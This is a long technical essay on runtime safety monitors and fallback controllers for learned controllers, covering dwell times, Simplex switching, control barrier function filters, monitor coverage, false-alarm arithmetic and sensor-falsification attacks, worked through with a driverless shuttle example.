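A fallback that starts on time can still act on the wrong information. It needs an estimate of the vehicle's state, including the speed of other road users, which a single image doesn't show. If the shuttle's fallback started with no history and needed five images to work out a pedestrian's speed, it would lose 0.4 s, or 6 m. Copying the learned controller's list of tracked objects would avoid this wait, but it would also copy any mistakes, as with a warm standby's snapshots. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with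 Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) instead design a fallback that uses only measurements that stay accurate when the vision system fails. In their drone example, these include the drone's tilt and speed but not its position.

The fallback may also need a starting value for its integrator, the running sum of past errors. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity accelerates the shuttle by about 0.5 m/s², and the integrator in its speed controller supplies the extra braking that cancels this. A fallback whose integrator starts at zero would slow the shuttle at only 4.5 m/s² until the sum built up. If the sum never built up enough, the shuttle would need 25 m to stop instead of 22.5 m.

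A common way to avoid a jolt is to set the integrator so that the fallback's first command equals the current one. This suits a planned handover or a takeover from a primary that has crashed, but it can be dangerous after a wrong command. Suppose the learned controller is accelerating at 1 m/s² towards an obstacle, and the rest of the fallback's formula calls for −5 m/s². Matching the commands would set the integrator to +6 m/s², so the fallback would also start by accelerating. The fallback should inherit the correction for the slope but not the command that the monitor has just rejected.

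The current plan matters if the vehicle is partway through a manoeuvre. If the shuttle is halfway into the next lane, a fallback that has no record of the lane change might stop across both lanes. Even if the fallback abandons the plan, it needs the steering angle and the position in the lane to choose a sensible path. All this information should carry a time stamp so that the fallback can correct for the data's age.

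### How long to stay in the fallback

As the fallback brakes, the trigger line moves closer to the shuttle, and the obstacle may soon be beyond that line again. If the learned controller regained control at once, it could speed up and cause another takeover. Passengers would feel the repeated switching as jerks.

Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. For example, a system might have two errors, *x* and *y*, that should both be zero. In each step, controller A changes *x* to 0.5*x* + 2*y* and *y* to 0.5*y*. Controller B changes *x* to 0.5*x* and *y* to 2*x* + 0.5*y*. Either controller alone brings both errors toward zero. But if they start at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and the controllers alternate at every step, starting with A, *y* is 4.25 after two steps, 19 after four and 86 after six. If each controller stays in charge for five steps at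 a time, the errors shrink by about 60% every ten steps.

The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, the shortest period that the system must spend with one controller before it switches again. Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, set a condition that a dwell time has to meet. If *x*ₖ is the state at switch number *k*, then

E[|*x*ₖ₊₁|²] ≤ *α* E[|*x*ₖ|²] + *βσ*²,

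where *α* is below 1 and the last term allows for random noise. In other words, apart from the noise, the state must shrink on average from one switch to the next. Engineers normally need a full model of the system to calculate the dwell time. The algorithm that Chekan and colleagues propose estimates it from data while the system runs, for systems with linear dynamics.

In that problem, someone else chooses the next mode and the algorithm chooses when to switch to it. In an emergency takeover, the monitor determines when to switch. A dwell time can therefore delay the return to the learned controller but must never delay the switch to the fallback. This restriction makes the necessary dwell time longer. In the example above, if controller B might have to take over from controller A after a single step, B has to stay active for six steps instead of five.

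The dwell time should also be longer than the delay in the control loop. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) demonstrates this on a 5G test network, where one program adds capacity for users who need quick responses and another removes capacity that appears unused. Each program acts on measurements that don't yet reflect the other's latest change, so they keep undoing each other's changes. Natanzi and Tang added an arbiter that rejects any change that comes too soon after the last one or is too small to matter. This reduced the swings in shared capacity from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, the units in which the network divides its radio capacity.

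The shuttle has the same problem with old data, although neither program is a fallback for the other. If the monitor ran its check again within 0.6 s of an alarm, it could be using data from before the brakes took hold. Using different thresholds for starting and ending an intervention also helps. Pan and colleagues set a higher threshold for raising an alarm than for clearing it, and they wait ten steps after an intervention before allowing another. The drawback of any such rule is that a false alarm lasts at least as long as the dwell time.

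### Preparing the response before the alarm

The fallback needs almost no start-up time if its response is ready before anything goes wrong. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and check a complete escape plan before each of the learned controller's commands takes effect. One cycle works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
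2. The fallback controller adds a series of commands that should bring the vehicle to a safe state, such as standing still.
3. A checker simulates the whole sequence.
4. If the sequence is safe at every step, the system stores it and executes its first command. If it is unsafe, or the check isn't finished in time, the system executes the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

For the shuttle, a stored sequence might be to hold 15 m/s for one cycle, brake for 30 cycles and then keep the brakes on. If one check ran late, the shuttle would still have a safe command to follow. It would brake for a tenth of a second, losing 0.5 m/s with a small jolt, and the learned controller would regain control as soon as a new sequence passed the check.

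The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another safe one, and the rest of a safe sequence is still safe after each step. So there is always a safe command to execute, however badly either controller behaves. The proof doesn't need a dwell time, since every return to the learned controller comes with a newly checked plan. In one simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks flew 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided, but with the checker all stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

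In this design, the safety argument depends on the checker and its model of the world instead of the fallback controller. If the model assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, a stored plan can become unsafe when one steps into the road. Sensing and braking delays also remain.

Sinha and colleagues prepare the fallback within model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, executes the first command and then plans again. Their version computes a normal plan and a fallback plan together and requires both to start with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle has already executed the first command of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest. The fallback plan must end somewhere the vehicle can stay safe without the failed sensor.

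In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road and would need to land if its vision failed. One controller kept a landing place available on the near side, slowed the drone down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller looked for a landing plan only after the failure, and its drone had to land on the road. The first controller slowed the drone down whether or not its vision failed, so this preparation makes every trip slower.

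These drone simulations used a perfect monitor. The safety proof also requires the alarm to come by the first step at which the vision error exceeds its limit. Preparing a plan saves start-up time, but it doesn't make up for a late alarm.

Some responses take longer to work out than any of these budgets allow. A 2024 design by Sinha and colleagues therefore uses a fast detector to give a slow language model more time. Suppose the shuttle is 40 m from an obstacle and the fallback is ready, so only the 0.2 s brake delay remains. At a steady 15 m/s, the shuttle must start an emergency stop within 0.97 s. If the fast detector immediately starts gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², the deadline moves to 2.7 s. A language model that needs two seconds to choose between stopping and steering around the obstacle could then finish in time, and if it didn't, the shuttle would make the emergency stop anyway.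 Gentle braking also does less harm than an emergency stop when the alarm is false, so designers can make the fast detector more sensitive.

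## How many dangerous situations does the monitor catch?

A fallback controller with its response ready still does nothing until the monitor raises an alarm. Detection coverage is the share of demands that a working monitor recognises in time for the fallback to prevent harm. (Diagnostic coverage, by contrast, concerns faults in the safeguard itself.)

Suppose the shuttle's monitor has a detection coverage of 90%. With a demand every 10,000 hours, it misses a danger about once per 100,000 hours, a harm rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a mechanic tests the monitor every 1,000 hours, its latent faults add 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, one-twentieth as much. In a fleet of 4,000 shuttles, misses would cause about 175 harmful events a year and latent faults about 9. Running the monitor all day and testing it every morning reduces only the harm from latent faults. Faster checking doesn't prevent many misses either,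 because a pedestrian in a dark coat who doesn't show up in one camera image probably won't show up in the next ten.

### What the percentage depends on

A coverage figure applies to one controller, one environment and one deadline. The controller and the environment determine which dangers arise and how hard they are to recognise. Only alarms raised before the deadline count. If the shuttle's monitor flags 96 out of 100 obstacles, but six of those alarms come too late for the brakes to prevent a collision, its coverage is 90%.

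*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) measures how early and how accurately monitors predict dangerous blood sugar levels in adults with an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. A baseline monitor that used only the average prediction warned of low blood sugar 0.6 minutes ahead on average, while one that allowed for uncertainty in the prediction warned 23.9 minutes ahead. Allowing for uncertainty also raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, from 0.54 to 0.96. For high blood sugar, the average warning time rose from 1.9 to 22.2 minutes, but the F1 score rose only from 0.56 to 0.63, so the monitor was still often wrong despite warning earlier.

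### When the learned controller improves

A monitor's coverage depends on which mistakes the learned controller makes, so a figure measured with one version of the controller may not hold for the next. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, therefore call it an "illusory" solution to measure coverage only once. Engineers using that solution would estimate the demand rate for each new version and multiply it by the previously measured share of demands that the monitor misses.

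Researchers trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor was a conventional program that tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner, which the network did not use, and braked if the car came too close to them. Each version of the network drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, and each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the trips with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. They counted earlier alarms as false. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, so a crash that it detected but could not avoid counted as a miss.

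| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal | C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

When there were twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 without the monitor crashed 26% less often than C2 without it, but C5 crashed 18% more often when both had the monitor. With the monitor, C5 did worse than C2 in all four traffic conditions tested, though better than C1. An engineer who assumed that C2's coverage still applied to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

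Terrosi and colleagues explain that, with training, a controller learns to handle situations that used to need the monitor, and the ones that remain may be too hard for the monitor as well. Suppose that 80 of every 100 demands on the shuttle's monitor are queues of stopped cars, of which it catches 98%, and 20 are pedestrians stepping out between parked vans, of which it catches 58%. Overall it catches 90% and misses 10 demands. If retraining removes 60 of the queue demands and changes nothing else, coverage drops to 78%, but the shuttle is safer because misses fall to 8.8. If the retrained controller also drives a little faster past parked vans and creates 30 pedestrian demands instead of 20, misses rise to 13, so the shuttle is more dangerous than before retraining even though the total number of demands has halved.

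If the monitor's coverage of each type of danger stays the same, an improved controller can make the vehicle less safe only by creating more of a type that the monitor handles badly. This suggests measuring coverage separately for each type, so that engineers can recalculate the total when the mix changes. The result is still an approximation, because a retrained controller may also change the dangers within a type, for example by approaching parked vans at a different speed, and this could change the monitor's coverage of that type.

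The simulated car was very immature and crashed every one to four kilometres without its monitor. The design also ruled out accidents caused by false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only to prove that the effect can happen, without saying how common it is. They suggest studying whether training a controller on the monitor's alarms would reduce coverage further. For now, they recommend testing the controller and monitor together after every retraining, which takes much more work than testing each alone.

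### A monitor that might be perfect

Retraining would not matter if the monitor caught every danger. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a pair of channels in which this is possible. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, while channel B is so simple that it may contain none. The idea came from assessing the shutdown systems at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where the primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and the secondary was hard-wired.

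For two ordinary channels, multiplying the failure probabilities underestimates how often both fail, because some demands are hard for both. Suppose each channel fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of demands and never on the rest, so that each fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard group, both fail on one demand in 10,000, compared with the one in a million obtained by multiplying.

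Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about B. They use the probability that B has any fault at all, *p*_B, instead of the probability that it fails on a demand. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A fails.
3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand.

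The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B, where *p*_A is the probability that A fails.

In their example, A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, which multiply to 10⁻⁵. They add another 10⁻⁵ for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both probabilities to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the 10⁻⁵ for shared causes unchanged.

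The argument treats *p*_A and *p*_B as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and one doubt can affect both estimates. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses this problem. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the approach as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

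A learned controller drives all the time instead of waiting for demands, so Littlewood and Rushby's version for monitors uses rates:

rate of missed dangers ≤ *M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*₁

rate of unneeded interventions ≤ *M*₂ + *F*₂ × *P*₂.

*F*_A is the rate at which the main controller breaks a safety rule, and *P*₁ is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss a violation. *P*₂ is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could make it intervene needlessly, and *F*₂ is how often a monitor with such a fault would do so. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover equipment that the controller and monitor share.

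With the shuttle's demand rate as *F*_A and a *P*₁ of 10⁻³, missed dangers occur at no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour, apart from those due to shared equipment. Unneeded interventions are harder to limit because they can happen without a mistake by the controller, so a low demand rate doesn't reduce them. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that either false alarms must have mild consequences or designers need very strong evidence against the faults that cause them, with *P*₂ perhaps as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests showing that *F*₂ is small would relax that requirement.

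A perfect monitor can still do harm if its designers chose the wrong thing to monitor. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, monitoring equipment on an Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and so a sign of a faulty data link. The aircraft was stalling and the roll rates were real, but the equipment reset the link, and the main flight displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier than monitoring for a low level in the engine tanks.

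The shuttle's test of whether an obstacle is less than 31.5 m away is simple enough that it might be perfect. Recognising the obstacle works better in some scenes than in others, and Littlewood and Rushby say that such a property should be described by its reliability rather than by whether it is perfect. Most of the shuttle's 10⁻⁵ misses per hour would come from recognition, and proving the distance test correct would not reduce those misses.

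### Shared sensors and shared training data

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that takes the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor might learn that the shuttle's controller makes mistakes when there is glare, but it cannot find an obstacle that the image doesn't show.

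Suppose 30% of the shuttle's demands arise because low sun hides an obstacle from the camera. If the monitor uses the same camera and misses all of these, its coverage is at most 70%. If it catches 97% of the others, its coverage is 68%. A laser scanner doesn't depend on sunlight, so it could catch most of the hidden obstacles. A separate sensor doesn't remove every shared difficulty, though, because a pedestrian behind a van is hidden from both cameras and lasers. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had its own laser scanner but still failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of crashes.

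Shared training data can also make the monitor's measured coverage too high. Networks trained on the same recordings can share the same gaps, and testing the monitor on recordings from the same collection may not reveal them. If the collection contains no wheelchair users, for example, the test won't include any either.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Designers can usually raise coverage by making the monitor more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. At the false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁶ per check used earlier, the shuttle makes one needless emergency stop every 28 hours, or about 360 for each real demand. A fleet of 4,000 shuttles would make about 1,700 a day.

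This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but consecutive checks use almost the same scene. If something like a drifting plastic bag typically sets off 20 checks in a row, the same false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ per check produces one needless stop every 560 hours, or 18 per demand. The rule that two checks must agree would reduce independent false alarms to one every 28 million hours, but it would prevent almost none of those that come in runs of 20.

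Even a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ per check is hard to achieve. In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of safe states. If each simulation step counts as one check, that is a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average, though the alarms probably came in bursts.

Needless stops can cancel out much of the benefit. If one in 1,000 injured a standing passenger, the shuttle's false alarms would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour, more than three times the rate of harm from missed dangers. The total, 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, would still be less than half the rate of 10⁻⁴ without a safeguard, and most of these injuries would be less serious than a collision. A more sensitive setting that raised coverage from 90% to 95% but doubled the number of false alarms would prevent one more collision per 200,000 hours and cause 7,200 extra needless stops in that time.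 It would be worth using only if fewer than one needless stop in 7,200 caused harm as serious as a collision.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures of a monitor's effects. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than an ideal one, and availability cost is the service lost because of the monitor. All three apply to a stated range of operating conditions. Safety gain can be negative if the monitor's mistakes do more harm than its successes prevent.

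No threshold removes both kinds of error. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal monitor as one that makes the best possible estimate of risk from its observations. Such a monitor can still be wrong, because it has only sensor readings, not the true state of the world. Suppose one in 1,000 "road clear" readings misses a pedestrian, and nothing in the data distinguishes that reading from the rest. The ideal monitor assigns all of these readings the same risk, so it must stop the bus for every one or for none.

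Designers rarely know the exact fraction of hidden pedestrians. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn a range for each probability in their model of the system, and their monitor uses the values in those ranges that give the highest risk. If the fraction of hidden pedestrians could be anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in 500, for example, the monitor would use one in 500. As long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, it never estimates a lower risk than the ideal monitor would. Wide ranges lead to more false alarms. Collecting more data where the model is least certain narrows them.

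### A cheap monitor that wakes a costly one

A monitor that analyses scenes in detail may need too much power to run in every cycle. One solution is a simple detector that runs all the time and switches on the detailed monitor when something looks unusual. The system raises an alarm only if both flag the scene, so it misses any danger that either one misses. If each catches 95% of dangers and their misses are independent, together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This rises to at most 95%, if they miss exactly the same dangers. In a pair where either monitor can raise the alarm alone, shared misses instead lower the catch rate, from 99.75% with independent misses to 95% with identical ones.

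Requiring the simple detector and the detailed monitor to agree reduces false alarms. Suppose the simple detector reacts to one harmless scene in 1,000 and the detailed monitor wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of those. The false-alarm probability is 10⁻⁶ per check, and at ten checks a second the detailed monitor wakes only 36 times an hour. Designers should therefore make the simple detector very sensitive and accept many needless wake-ups. If it caught 99.9% of dangers and the detailed monitor still caught 95% of those, the two would catch about 95% of all dangers.

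Those wake-ups also help reveal faults. If the detailed monitor starts 36 times an hour, a start-up fault will soon show up. If an hour of ordinary driving passed without a wake-up, the first detector would probably be broken.

However, the detailed monitor takes time to start. If it needed half a second to start and produce a result, the shuttle would travel 7.5 m in that time, and some dangers that both stages detected would count as misses because the detection came too late. The first detector could begin gentle braking in the meantime, as in the two-speed language-model design described earlier.

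### Why misses are hard to measure

By the rule of thumb used earlier for takeovers, a monitor that catches *n* demands in a row has a miss rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule holds because a monitor with miss rate *m* has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n*, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. Showing that the shuttle's monitor misses fewer than 10% of dangers therefore takes about 30 demands in a row without a miss, or 300,000 hours of service. A single bus would need 68 years, and a trial fleet of ten nearly seven. A fleet of 4,000 would need only six days, but it would be carrying passengers before the monitor had been shown to work.

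Even a good monitor may fail a test that requires 30 demands without a miss. One that misses only 5% of dangers has a 21% chance of passing. Retraining the controller also changes the mix of demands, so the monitor's earlier record may no longer apply.

Field records don't always show what counts as a demand. If the monitor stops the bus, the learned controller might have braked on its own a moment later. If the monitor misses a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, there may be no record of a problem. Some engineers could settle the first case by replaying the scene in a simulator without the monitor, much as Terrosi and colleagues compared trips with and without one.

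Simulation can also produce demands much faster. If the monitor missed none of 3,000 simulated demands, the same formula would put its miss rate below 0.1%, but only for the mix of dangers in the simulator. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, if test cases occur in the same proportions as in real operation and the method for judging each result is sound. Both conditions are hard to meet for street scenes. Suppose the shuttle's monitor catches 98% of simulated dangers, but the simulator leaves out a type that makes up 10% of real demands, and the monitor catches only half of those. The true miss rate is then 6.8%, more than three times the 2% measured in simulation.

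Simulated sensors are another weakness. Terrosi and colleagues had to simplify their simulated laser scanner because a realistic one took too much computing. The injected and foam obstacles described earlier test more of the real equipment, but only for dangers that somebody thought of. Engineers can check a simulator by recreating the few real demands they have and seeing whether the simulated monitor reacts at the same moment as the real one. That would reveal inaccurate physics or sensors, but not types of danger that have yet to occur.

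### Random errors and deliberate ones

Once engineers have measured how often a monitor errs, they can include its errors in the safety calculation. Kaczmarek proposed a way to do this in *Neurocomputing* in 2026. According to Al-Eryani's preprint *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with measured rates of misses and false alarms and a measured range of detection delays, then derives an upper limit on the probability of failure over a set period. A simple version for the shuttle might start from a monitor that recognises 95% of dangers, and 95% of those in time. This gives a coverage of about 90% and, over a year of service (4,380 hours), about a 4% chance of at least one harmful miss.

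This approach works only if errors occur at a measurable rate. An attacker who falsifies the monitor's measurements can choose when and how to do it, so past error rates are a poor guide to the risk. Al-Eryani studies this problem in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller balances load between cells and the monitor relies partly on reports from phones.

Suppose the shuttle has two distance sensors, one reading 40 m and the other 20 m, and an attacker may have falsified either one. The monitor can't determine which is right. With three sensors, the two correct readings agree, so the monitor can identify the false one. In general, to withstand *q* falsified measurements, it must still be possible to work out the system's state after removing any 2*q* of the measurements. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a monitor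 that intervenes only when the system has really crossed its trigger line. The proof of necessity assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the states the attacker wants to hide.

If the condition fails, the attacker can make a safe state and a dangerous one produce identical measurements, and no amount of computing can tell them apart. In a simulated network of six cells that could withstand one falsified measurement, Al-Eryani falsified two. A monitor that relied on the attacker's version never intervened, although the load rose to 53 times its limit. Another monitor considered every state consistent with the measurements and acted on the worst of them, which kept the load below 58% of the limit. A simple least-squares estimate, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, also triggered a takeover in time.

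Acting on the worst case protects safety but makes service worse, because an attacker can then force the fallback to take over whenever they like. Measurements that outsiders can't falsify are a better defence. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the simulated network could withstand one false measurement. With a third, it could withstand false values for all six measurements from phones, because the trusted counters alone were enough to determine the load. The shuttle would similarly need enough sensors that an attacker can't tamper with to locate obstacles without the others.

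The attack is harder to carry out than one might infer from the theorem, because it requires a very accurate model of the network. When the attacker's model had a 1% error, the monitor detected the attack in 92% of trials. The simulations used a simplified linear model and an attacker who always falsified the same measurements.

An attacker can also create a real danger instead of faking a measurement, for example by stepping in front of the bus. The monitor then works normally, and the outcome depends on the fallback controller. In Al-Eryani's test of this case, the fallback controller could handle the load when attackers added up to two extra phone sessions per period to one cell, but not when they added five.

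## Should the safety layer wait for a limit or adjust every command?

Once a monitor has recognised a danger, the system can respond abruptly or gradually. A Simplex switch gives the fallback full control only when the vehicle reaches a boundary, whereas a safety filter can adjust every command along the way. Hobbs and colleagues treat both as forms of run-time assurance. Each design takes a desired command and must output one that keeps the system safe and otherwise stays as close as possible to the desired one.

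### How a filter chooses a command

In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u*_F as the *u* in *U* that minimises |*u* − *u*_L|², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*(*x*).

- *u*_L is the learned controller's command, and *u*_F is the command that the filter sends to the actuators.
- *U* is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
- *h*(*x*) is the control barrier function. It measures the safety margin in state *x*, and it is zero or more inside the recoverable set and negative outside it.
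- d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which that margin would change under command *u*.
- *γ* is a positive constant that limits how fast the margin may shrink.

The closer the vehicle is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary the margin may not shrink at all. The designer has to choose *h* so that at every state in the recoverable set, at least one command in *U* meets the condition.

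For the shuttle, *u* is the acceleration, which can go no lower than −5 m/s². A natural margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. The distance *d* shrinks at rate *v*, and *v* changes at rate *u*, so

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/5.

Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives

*u* ≤ −5 + 5*γh*/*v*.

Suppose *γ* is 1 per second and the learned controller wrongly holds 15 m/s, so *u*_L = 0. The table shows what each design would do at each distance if the shuttle were still travelling at 15 m/s and there were no delays.

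| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's command | Switch's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 37.5 m | +7.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5 m | 15 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 25 m | 2.5 m | −4.2 m/s² | −4.2 m/s² | 0 |
| 22.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

In practice, the filtered shuttle would have slowed down before it reached the distances in the last rows. Its braking would increase smoothly from 37.5 m, peak at just over 4.3 m/s² and slow it to walking pace about half a metre from the obstacle. The switch would do nothing for another 15 m and then brake fully.

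The constant *γ* determines how early the filter acts. At 15 m/s, it starts to brake 15/*γ* metres before the emergency line, so with *γ* = 5 it would start braking when the obstacle was 25.5 m away. As *γ* grows, the filter behaves more like the switch.

A small *γ* makes braking gentler but interferes with more normal stops. If the learned controller brakes at 2.5 m/s² and aims to stop *g* metres behind a queue, the filter intervenes unless *g* is at least 0.625/*γ*². This minimum is 0.6 m when *γ* is 1 and 2.5 m when *γ* is 0.5. With *γ* at 0.5, the filter would therefore intervene unnecessarily every time a shuttle stopped 2 m behind a queue. But it would add only about 0.3 m/s² of braking, which few passengers would notice, whereas a switch that triggered wrongly would cause an emergency stop.

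Intervening early also makes the shuttle less sensitive to an outdated model. If a heavier battery limited braking to 4 m/s², the shuttle with the switch would hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s, as calculated earlier, and the one with the filter would hit it at less than 2 m/s. The improvement comes from the extra 15 m, since a switch that triggered at 37.5 m would stop the shuttle with over 9 m to spare.

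A filter still needs a fallback for cases where no command in *U* meets the condition. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, for example, *h* is −7.5 m and the formula requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which the shuttle can't do. The designer has to specify a response in advance, such as full braking.

### Running in every cycle, acting rarely

The strongest practical argument for filtering is that it reveals faults early. Every command passes through the filter on its way to the brakes, so if the filter's computer crashes or the connector behind it corrodes, the fault shows up at the next normal stop. The same fault in an idle fallback could stay hidden for years.

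A switch can have much of this advantage if its designers route commands the same way. In the pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built, the neural network has no access to the motor. It sends each command to the protected part of the system, which passes it on or uses the safe controller's command instead. The protected part also detects when the network's command is late, which matters because the route through the network took up to 3.98 ms of a 4 ms cycle, while computing the safety index took less than half a microsecond.

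Normal driving doesn't test the constraint in either layout. Engineers say a constraint binds when it forces a change in the command. When the shuttle's constraint doesn't bind, *u*_F equals *u*_L, so a broken filter that only copied its input would be as hard to notice as the monitor stuck on "acceptable".

A safety layer's limits may seldom take effect, as with the rover that Nesti and colleagues tested. Its safety layer limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in an outer zone around obstacles and 1 m/s in a middle zone, and stops the rover in an inner zone. Because the neural network never commanded more than 1 m/s, the two speed limits had no effect in normal runs. They took effect when the researchers sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and when they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover finished the course under this attack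 without a safety stop.

A filter that intervenes slightly at ordinary stops would reveal this kind of fault. With *γ* = 0.5, the shuttle's filter should add a little braking at every queue, so a day without any added braking would be a sign that it had stopped working. The designer would accept harmless false interventions in exchange for a daily test, but the test would cover only the gentlest corrections.

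### The cost of switching

After a takeover, the vehicle performs only as well as its fallback. In early Simplex systems, the controller that had been replaced stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a system that automatically returns control to the learned controller and retrains it while the fallback is in control.

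While the fallback drives, the neural network keeps proposing commands, but they are not carried out. The system simulates each one for a single step, and the training algorithm penalises any that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable set. The network regains control when a longer simulation shows that it would not soon trigger another takeover. In a simpler version, it regains control when the vehicle is far enough from the switching line.

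Phan and colleagues simulated 10,000 trips by a rover through a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over on 456 trips, producing about 71,000 training updates for the network. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Retraining reduced the number of trips with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for three million more steps helped less. In a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained network, the fallback took over on 250 of the first 400 runs and on none of the remaining 9,600.

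The rover was trained and tested with obstacles in the same places, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar ground. Retraining in service changes which dangers remain, so a monitor's coverage, measured before retraining, may no longer hold. As the network improves, the fallback takes over less often and gets less testing in real use.

A newer experiment shows how much a cautious rule for handing back control can cost. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, simulated a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. The learned controller could drive at up to 1 m/s, and the fallback at up to 0.5 m/s. These are the results on a track with square corners, with 30 runs for each controller:

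| Controller | Average distance from path | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.164 m | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained controller alone | 0.305 m | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained controller with Simplex | 0.182 m | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained controller alone | 1.092 m | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained controller with Simplex | 0.198 m | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

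Simplex kept both learned controllers within the limit. But on this track, the trained controller with Simplex was no faster than the fallback alone and followed the path slightly less accurately. One reason is the dwell time of 12.45 s, the longest the fallback took to settle in the researchers' simulations. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the trained controller with Simplex was about 9% faster than the fallback and more accurate.

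A switch can also take over when it didn't need to. Suppose the shuttle approaches a wall at the end of a street, where its learned controller always turns left. The fallback can only brake, so the switch triggers 22.5 m from the wall even though the turn would have been safe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can be safe but interrupt the untrusted controller unnecessarily. They trained a neural network to switch between the controllers, with a reward for using the untrusted one and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state.

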